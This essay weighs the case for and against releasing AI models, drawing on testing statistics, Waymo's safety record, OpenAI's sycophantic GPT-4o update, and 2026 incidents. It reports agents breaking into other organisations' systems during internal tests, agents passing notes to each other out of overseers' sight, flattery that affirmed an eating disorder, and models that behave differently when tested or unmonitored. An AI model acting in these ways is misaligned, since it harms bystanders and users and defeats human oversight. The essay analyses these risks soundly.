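The driverless taxi company Waymo has one of the largest safety records of any system that relies on machine learning. In September 2026 it published an analysis of more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

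The method can be applied without knowing why a car brakes or turns. On a page with data up to March, Waymo says it estimates the human crash rate from police reports, adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. By this estimate, human drivers have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.71. Over the 220.6 million miles Waymo had driven by then, human drivers would have had about 860 such crashes and Waymo had about 157, a gap too large to be due to chance. The human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat.

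There is much less evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. Having no failures in n trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n, so even 270 million miles without a death would only show a rate below about 1.1 per 100 million, close to the human average.

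The record also covers only certain roads. Analysts cautioned that the cars in the dataset drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

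It was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May and gradually brought back freeway rides from late July. But the problem returned. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the department's complaint of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would have missed them, even though regulators saw them as a warning of worse to come.

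Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so a car on the road today may differ from the ones that drove many of the miles behind its crash statistics. Waymo pools results from different software versions, partly because separating them would leave too few miles to analyse. It says it decides before release whether a new version is safe enough, using a safety case rather than crash statistics, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

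Waymo's results are strong evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Nobody had to explain how the software works to establish this. But the results depended on a fixed task, a good human benchmark and a type of failure that people notice and report. They were also of little help in predicting problems on freeways.

### How an AI model differs from a drug

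A drug has a fixed chemical structure, and a regulator approves it for particular illnesses at particular doses, although doctors also prescribe drugs for other purposes and patients differ from the people in the trials. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. The same model may write a wedding speech in one conversation and manage a company's servers in another, and its success at the first is weak evidence that it will succeed at the second.

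A drug's effect on the body is also fairly stable. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin always works by the same mechanism, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Developers also replace or retrain their models every few months. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a classic paper on software used in aircraft and nuclear plants, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned that an attempt to repair one fault can introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They thought the only way to become confident in a repair was to run the software for a long time and see no failure from it. Retraining a neural network changes many weights at once, so a developer has even less reason to assume that old test results still hold.

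Another difference between AI and a drug such as aspirin is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. In drug trials, the expectations of patients and doctors can affect the results, so researchers often hide who has received the drug and who has received a dummy pill. AI testers would have to hide the test from the model itself, which is getting harder as models improve.

Drug companies try a new drug on a small number of consenting volunteers before they give it to thousands of patients. Consent matters morally, and the small number limits how many people suffer if the drug turns out to be dangerous. Developers also test models before release, sometimes with selected users, but a finished model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. Many of those it harms may never have used it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which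 was not an OpenAI customer at the time.

The last difference is that a drug's failures are mostly independent. Whether one patient has a bad reaction depends largely on that patient's body, so cases appear one at a time and doctors can raise the alarm before the drug harms many more people. Copies of a model, however, share weights, so if one copy mishandles a situation, the others probably will too. A trick that gets one user past the model's restrictions can also spread online to thousands.

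Failures that happen together are harder to foresee from a good record. Two AI services might each handle ten billion uses a day and fail once in a billion uses on average. In the first, failures are independent, so about ten happen every day and the operator soon learns the rate. In the second, each day there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a shared flaw causes 10,000 failures at once, and otherwise there are none. The second operator has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of seeing no failures in the first 300 days, and could easily believe that the service was perfect.

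Shared flaws also weaken a common safeguard, having one AI system check another. Suppose two systems each miss one dangerous action in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same action only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than independence would predict. Different teams made similar mistakes, and an input that made one version fail was often difficult for the others as well. A monitor trained on much the same data as the model it watches could have the same problem.

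### What a clean record can prove

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The table shows how many trials without a failure it takes to establish a given failure rate, and what that rate would mean for a service with ten billion uses a day.

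| Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures per day at ten billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 10,000 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 10 |

Whether ten failures a day is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. Ten badly translated menus would not matter, but ten deaths a day would come to 3,650 a year. A service of this size would handle three billion uses in a little over seven hours, so its developer could gather the necessary evidence quickly after release, but gathering it beforehand would be far harder. The developer would also have to recognise the failures. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised break-ins by its models missed one of the four cases the company eventually found, even though these were fairly dramatic failures.

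Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what someone should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with almost no opinion about the software's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. Civil aviation often requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testers would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to give a 50% chance of another billion, and a single machine would take about 114,000 years to run that long.

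An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence needs less testing, but most of the final confidence must then come from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failing, and can test it for only 1,000. They can reach that conclusion only if they more or less believed it before the test began. An engineer can get such confidence in a bridge from well-tested theory, which lets her calculate how it will respond to a load that nobody has yet put on it and then add a margin of safety. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software seldom allows this, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output. Testers can do without understanding an AI system in the conditions they are able to sample, but understanding would be most valuable in other conditions, where they need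 something like it to draw conclusions.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns as well. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units, and the average had risen to 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. The most frequent faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems studied by another researcher, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

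All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. If they do not, the bound can collapse. Suppose that a model passes three million trials, but that one real use in 1,000 involves a kind of situation that the trials never covered. The trials reveal nothing about the failure rate there, which could be as high as 100%. The bound on the overall failure rate is then:

(0.999 × one in a million) + (0.001 × 1) ≈ one in 1,000

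The result is about 1,000 times weaker than the one-in-a-million figure the testers thought they had shown, and more trials of the same kind would barely improve it. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Waymo's experience on freeways fits this warning.

The number of trials can also be misleading. If testers produce three million conversations by rewording 1,000 basic scenarios, and the model treats every version of a scenario alike, they have run only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 0.3%. The bound doesn't apply to attackers, who search for a rare failure that ordinary users would come across only by accident, and then repeat it as often as it works.

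Cheaper computing has helped with only part of this. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective, says that engineers could now simulate very large numbers of tests, but that this moved the doubt to whether the test set-up was trustworthy. AI developers face the same doubt when they run thousands of copies of a model in parallel. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the set-up was supposed to have no internet connection but had one. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it, and what they already know about systems of that kind.

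### Where tested reliability is enough

Good test results can justify using an opaque system if testers can sample the situations it will meet, if people will notice when it fails, and if neither a single failure nor a shared flaw would do more damage than society is willing to risk. Systems that sort post, translate manuals, or mark suspicious areas on medical scans for a doctor to check can meet these conditions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a strong case against opaque systems that act on their own in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

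The standard a system must meet also depends on what it would replace. Littlewood and Strigini observe that where human surgeons make many mistakes, even a moderately reliable robot could lower the risk. Waymo meets this standard for injuries on city streets but has yet to meet it for deaths, and regulators have decided that it does not yet drive safely enough on freeways.

An everyday chatbot falls somewhere in between. Developers can measure how often it makes mistakes in common tasks, and most of those mistakes do limited harm. But people occasionally ask the same model for help with an attack, and a low average error rate is not very reassuring if one success could be catastrophic. The argument is weakest for agents that work unsupervised with access to important systems, where they could cause irreversible harm. It is also weak for models with open weights, because users can alter them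 after testing.

Developers can give a system a narrower job so that it needs only as much reliability as testing can confirm. When Littlewood and Strigini were writing, British nuclear guidelines did not let plant designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 uses, however good it seemed, so designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. A tester can check a claim of one in 10,000 with 30,000 failure-free trials. Similarly, an AI agent that can only draft payments, with a person or a simple program enforcing a spending limit, does not need to be nearly as reliable as one that controls the whole account. The limit has to work even when the agent fails, so it should not depend on another model with the same weaknesses.

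## Arguments for release: learning, benefit and defence

Tests before release cover only the situations that testers think of and have the resources to try. OpenAI sees this as a reason to release models, because it can learn about their faults from real use while the models are still too weak to do much damage. Supporters of release also argue that delay hurts people the model would have helped, and that society needs strong AI to protect itself from other AI. They add that companies often keep running unreleased models internally, where the models can still do harm.

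### Learning from use

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing gradually stronger models iterative deployment. The policy grew out of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that the company announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. In May it adopted staged release, which meant publishing larger versions one at a time and sharing the biggest two with outside partners who would study the risks. In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the version already public could change that plan.

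By November, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest version 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the weights.

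This was weak evidence of safety, as OpenAI partly acknowledged when it wrote that it could not be aware of all threats. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, now calls the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. Little harm followed, but that does not show that the caution was a mistake. In 2019 nobody knew what people would do with such a model, and nine months was a fairly short time to spend finding out.

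OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company later became less cautious. OpenAI used to expect AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as though they were much more powerful, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, which would let developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

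1. Some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a model for their own purposes.
2. At the current level of capability, those faults do limited harm, and developers can fix them.
3. Models improve gradually enough for the lessons from one to apply to the next.
4. Developers and society have time to act on the lessons before the next model arrives.
5. So releasing each model makes later models safer than they would be if developers kept them in the laboratory.

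### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how release can expose a fault. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

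OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem. Its automated tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the good test results and the response from users.

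Release exposed the fault within about three days, but OpenAI could probably have found it earlier. It already had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Its testers had also noticed something before the release. Afterwards the company promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely.

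User feedback had also helped cause the fault. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Developers who learn from use therefore have to separate what users like from what is good for them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

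Sycophancy is also unusually easy to find this way, because users see it and complain. They would be much less likely to notice subtly insecure code, or a model that misbehaved only when its inputs suggested that nobody was monitoring it.

### How many users a developer needs

A developer can learn about many faults without releasing a model to everyone. Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000. By the rule used earlier for failure-free trials, a trial with 300,000 users has about a 95% chance of producing at least one case:

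1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.95

This trial harms three people on average, while a release to 500 million people would harm about 5,000. If the fault were ten times rarer, the trial would need to be ten times larger, but it would still harm three people on average. The need to learn is therefore a good argument for widening access gradually, but a poor one for giving a new model to hundreds of millions of people within days.

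The calculation assumes that somebody recognises the first cases. OpenAI did not recognise them in its small trial of the GPT-4o update, because the trial measured whether people liked the model, and they did. The calculation also assumes that the first cases are tolerable, which would not be true of a fault that could kill thousands of people at once.

Developers can learn some things without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to build new tests. But staff are not a good sample of the public, and a company would be unlikely to learn from its own engineers how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

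### Whether progress is gradual enough

Iterative deployment makes most sense if each model resembles the last. In the same statement that explains the policy, OpenAI warns that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Pachocki now expects jumps in capability over the next few years at least as large as those since 2023, and expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of developing their successors. If he is right, much of what a company learns about one model might not apply to the next.

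OpenAI has also described conditions under which the policy would stop working. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) considers two futures. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies and society has a chance to adapt. In the other, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, develops at a speed people have never seen, and they may be unable to adapt in the normal way. The company thought it obvious that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. For models whose risks outweigh their benefits, it has named alternatives such as limiting them to trusted users, or releasing technologies the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

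The disagreement between supporters and critics of iterative deployment is mostly about how close AI is to the point where learning from release becomes too dangerous, and whether anyone would recognise that point soon enough.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People may also learn about a problem too late to do much about it. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, made this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets it out step by step. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that people often lacked one or the other. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become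 "costly and slow".

His example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the effects of leaded petrol or air pollution. Later the effects were obvious, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing many other things.

OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update in about a day shows that a company that hosts its model can correct the model's behaviour quickly. This does not refute Collingridge, because the habits people have formed around the model are harder to correct. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Restoring last week's version does nothing to reduce this sort of dependence, which can build up over many releases that each seem harmless.

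Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects were doomed. He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily, rather than a ban on new technologies until societies understood them. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he also offered remedies that later writers have neglected, including keeping several options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. In AI, his advice would favour hosted services over open weights, and would count against letting hospitals, banks and governments all come to depend on the same few models.

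Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and a developer who cannot predict any harm has no way to know how much flexibility to buy or which options people will later want kept open. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated the dilemma, because people can usually make some predictions about a new technology, and these improve with experience. He recommends that at least some of the options under development be easy to correct.

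Croy's objection seems right for AI, because developers know something about the dangers. They have good evidence that new models can break into computer systems, so they can justify paying for precautions against break-ins. Collingridge's argument is harder to answer for slow changes that nobody is measuring. Iterative deployment works for these changes only if developers learn faster than people come to depend on their products. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in stages and about a week to roll out GPT-6 Astra.

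### The cost of delay

If a company spends two extra months testing a useful model, people go without it for two months. Some might lose only a little convenience, but someone whose illness the model would have caught could lose her life. Those who argue from benefit say that a death a model could have prevented matters as much as a death it causes, so a company that delays is also responsible for the results. OpenAI expects AI to help people understand their health, speed up drug development and give students personal tutoring. Even Pachocki, who wants the industry to slow down, hopes for new therapies and says that people close to him have found ChatGPT's health information helpful.

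In principle, a company could compare the two kinds of loss. Delay is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of disaster × harm from the disaster > benefit lost per month × months of delay

Suppose a model would save 100 lives a month, and a two-month delay would let the company find and fix a flaw that might otherwise cause a disaster killing 100,000 people. The 200 deaths the model would have prevented in those two months are outweighed if the delay lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points, since 0.002 × 100,000 = 200. A drug regulator can often make a rough estimate like this from trials, but the developer of an opaque system may have little idea whether two months of testing would lower the risk by 2 percentage points or by nothing. So two people who agree about the value of a life and the benefits of the model can still disagree about whether to wait.

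Waymo's driverless taxis provide one of the better measures of the harm that delay can do. The company estimates that its cars had avoided about 703 injury crashes by the end of March 2026 and 841 by the end of June. If regulators had kept the cars off the road for those three months, there would have been roughly 140 more injury crashes by the same estimates. The figure does not measure how many deaths the cars prevented, or the benefits of general-purpose models, which do a much wider range of work and have no comparable record.

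The count of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users measures how many people use the service, not how much they benefit from it. People presumably get something out of a service they keep coming back to, but users in the GPT-4o trial also liked a version that OpenAI soon judged to be bad for them.

When a company delays a new chatbot but keeps its current one available, users lose only the added benefit of the new model. That loss may be close to nothing for someone who wants help with a letter, but it may be almost the whole benefit for a scientist whose problem only the new model can solve.

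The public can also benefit from a model that it cannot use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Anyone can use a proof once its author publishes it. But an AI tutor or medical adviser cannot benefit the public in this way, because it has to deal with each person separately.

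### Strong models for defence

Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep quickly training far more capable models is that society will need them to defend itself against other AI. Models are becoming better than any person at breaking into computer systems, and he believes there is only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical systems. He expects worse dangers later. Someone could train an agent to do harm, and the agent might go further than its operator intended. AI might also help people engineer pathogens. He wants powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new defences.

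This is mainly an argument for building strong models and giving them to defenders. It supports public release only to the extent that defenders are members of the public. In cybersecurity many are, because every hospital, school and small business with a server has to protect it, and no company could list them all. Guardrails can also hinder defenders. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) links to an earlier Fortune report that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-source model to fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents, after the guardrails on American models had hampered its defence.

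In April 2026 Anthropic tried giving selected defenders first access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it feared would make large cyberattacks more likely. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access to a group of big technology and cybersecurity firms through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page document on the model's capabilities, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling.

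The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. But Anthropic wrote in its announcement, which appears in Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic Claude Mythos trial closed to the public*, that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

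A head start helps only if defenders can find flaws, fix them and install the fixes before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose defenders find 5,000 serious flaws and can repair 100 a week, and attackers catch up after 26 weeks. By then the defenders have repaired 2,600, but 2,400 remain, and an attacker may need only one. The defenders are still much better off than if both sides had received the model on the same day, but the number of flaws they have found is a poor guide to how safe they are.

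By November Anthropic was offering the same underlying model in two forms, which it described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This gives the public most of the benefit of a new model and lets approved defenders use abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But it offers less protection than withholding the model did, because someone who gets past Fable's safeguards may reach abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for approved users. Anthropic also has to judge which applicants to trust.

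*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We must not be scared by Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes"), a 2026 commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, attacks Pachocki's argument more directly. It calls this a standard arms-race argument that cancels out his appeal for everyone to slow down. If a company holds both that it must be the fastest and that everyone should go slower, the commentary argues, only the first will ever happen. The commentary is not neutral, since it urges China to keep up its pace, but the tension is real. Pachocki could reply that he wants a slowdown that all companies share and would rather be ahead until there is one. He also says that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary.

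His argument is also weakened by its call for defenders to have *aligned* AI, because he writes in the same essay that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A model that can find flaws in every major operating system could do enormous damage if it misbehaved, whoever was using it. The need for defence is therefore a good reason to give strong models, under close supervision, to people who secure critical systems, but a weaker reason to build stronger ones as fast as possible.

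### Internal deployment as the alternative

By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it has already trained the model and is often using it. If it decides against release, its staff and automated systems may keep using the model to write code, do research and help build its successor. People who oppose a release often compare it instead with a world in which the model does not exist.

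Companies were openly facing this choice by late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at both companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees also said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

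The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of the staff at two large companies. But in the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models.

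The 2026 incidents support Anthropic's point, since both companies' models were in internal tests when they broke into other organisations' systems. Gioino adds that OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to each other for months before they attacked Hugging Face.

Models inside a company may have fewer guardrails than the public versions. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned of this at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026. Chan said internal models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that companies had not deployed internal safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents but named none. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic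 said its models had been running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

Testers can have a good reason to turn some safeguards off, because they cannot find out whether a model is able to carry out an attack if it refuses to try. But the test then has to be much more securely contained, and someone has to monitor it. The companies were wrong to remove the safeguards without ensuring either.

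All this shows that withholding a model is not enough to make it safe, but not that releasing it would be safer. Suppose internal use of a model carries a 1% chance of disaster each year, and public release would add another 2 percentage points. The total risk is then 1% without release and 3% with it, because the company normally goes on using the model internally. To justify release on safety grounds, someone has to explain how it would reduce the internal risk. For example, outside users might discover faults that staff had missed, or a company might build better monitoring because it had customers to protect, though it could also do that without releasing the model.

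### Power inside the companies

The better argument against keeping models internal is that it would concentrate power. A company that kept its strongest models to itself could use them to do research, write software and find weaknesses in other people's systems, while everyone else had only weaker models. Pachocki warns of a world in which a few people with a large computer could do what once took thousands of experts. Altman sees a choice between a small handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding that power in a decentralised way, and says that OpenAI aims to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He and Greg Brockman add in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that commercial competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, and they also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative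 to people.

The concern is serious, but ordinary release does only a little to address it, because it gives the public useful tools without much control over the people who make them. People who use a hosted model depend on the company, which can change the model, raise the price or cut them off. The company can also keep a stronger model for itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI were both doing in November, according to Mills's sources.

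Publishing the weights would transfer much more power, because anyone with enough computing equipment could run the model without the company's permission. That would include attackers, and the company could not withdraw the weights if the model turned out to be dangerous. A company could instead let outside inspectors examine its internal models and how it uses them. This would make abuse harder to hide, though the company would still decide what the models were used for.

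## Arguments against release: consent, precaution and irreversible harm

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A released model can likewise expose millions of people to risks they never agreed to take. Critics of release object that a developer has no right to impose those risks. They also argue that nobody should risk a disaster whose probability is unknown, and that a company should learn more before it does something it cannot undo.

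### Risk without consent

Governments and companies often judge a risk by adding up everyone's expected gains and losses. Suppose a release would benefit the developer by 100 units and its users by 150, but harm bystanders by 120. The net gain of 130 counts in favour of release, even though the bystanders only lose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that this method ignores who gains and who loses, and whether people chose the risk or had it forced on them.

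The consent argument starts from this complaint.

1. Releasing a frontier model puts people at risk of serious harm, including people who never use it.
2. Many of them have not agreed to the risk and have no practical way to avoid it.
3. Much of the gain goes to the developer and its customers.
4. It is wrong to impose a serious risk on people mainly for the benefit of others, unless they consent or something else justifies it.
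5. So release is wrong unless the developer has their consent or some other justification.

Any consent people give by using the model is probably not informed, because the developer of an opaque system often cannot tell them how likely it is to harm them. A surgeon, by contrast, can tell a patient that one in 200 people die from an operation. Patients do sometimes agree to experimental treatments with unknown risks, but their doctors have to tell them that the risks are unknown.

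Users and the wider public also benefit from release, so the claim about who gains is only partly true. But the people who gain most are often not those most at risk. A small clinic that has never bought an AI product can still lose its patient records to an attacker who uses one.

### Whether every technology needs consent

Nearly every useful activity puts somebody at risk without their consent. A bakery that delivers bread by van slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. If it needed the consent of every pedestrian, any one of them could stop the deliveries. Requiring everyone's consent would prevent AI companies, or anyone else, from releasing anything.

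Hansson has suggested a way round this. He thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. The pedestrian eats bread, and probably rides in cars herself. Elected governments set speed limits, drivers need licences, and if a van hits her, its insurer pays. She never agreed to this van, but she benefits from a system that lets it on the road and limits what it may do.

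This defence is weaker for AI companies, because they set most of their own guardrails. Hansson's view would allow releases under public rules that share the benefits and compensate victims, so it supports creating such rules more than banning AI.

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. To decide which risks are fair, they compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Johann Frick imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick favours the second because it offers every child a better prospect, even though about 1,000 will almost certainly die.

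Ex ante contractualism judges a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that this view has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that contractualists should instead judge complaints by what actually happens to people. By that standard, a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child who limps.

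Suppose a release gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so that about 1,000 deaths are likely. If everyone gains more from the model than they lose from the risk, nobody has a good complaint before the outcome is known. If half of them gain nothing, the strength of their complaint depends on what the others gain. If the model would cut a patient's risk of death by one in 1,000, the patient has a much stronger claim than a bystander facing a one-in-a-million risk. But if the model only saves each user a few minutes, the bystander's complaint might be stronger, however many users there are.

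Frick's approach explains how imposing a risk can be fair without consent, but it is less helpful with disasters that would strike everyone together. If a shared flaw has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in a population of a billion, each person is as likely to die as if they each faced a separate one-in-a-million risk. The two cases look much alike if only individual prospects count, even though the first could wipe out a society.

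### Release as an experiment on society

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a more practical test in 2016. He regards the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, because people discover some of its effects only by using it. Medical researchers ask each subject for informed consent, but nobody can ask every bystander to a new technology. Van de Poel therefore adapted the principles of medical ethics into a longer set of conditions, which include the following:

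- The organisers have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks.
- They contain the risks, expand gradually, monitor the results and are willing and able to stop.
- The people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw.
- A body with democratic legitimacy has approved it.
- The hazards and benefits fall fairly, and vulnerable people have extra protection.
- Any harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation.

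OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update met some of these conditions, since the company tried it on a small group first and withdrew it quickly. But OpenAI could have learned about the fault in other ways, and the update put vulnerable people, such as those with eating disorders, at particular risk.

Companies could meet most of the conditions for a hosted service by expanding access more slowly, telling people what remains unknown and paying for the harm they cause, but they cannot meet the condition about stopping if they publish a model's weights. Bystanders cannot withdraw from either kind of release, so there is a strong case for having a public body approve both.

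### The precautionary principle

People who worked with asbestos often got lung disease, but for years the lack of scientific proof gave governments a reason not to act. By the time scientists established the connection, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. Cases like this led to the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger doesn't justify ignoring it.

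The precautionary principle has many versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, went further. It called for precautions whenever an activity threatened health or the environment, and it put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity.

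Philosophers have tried to make the idea precise with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule gives silly results if applied everywhere. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 points, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first because its worst case is one point better, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

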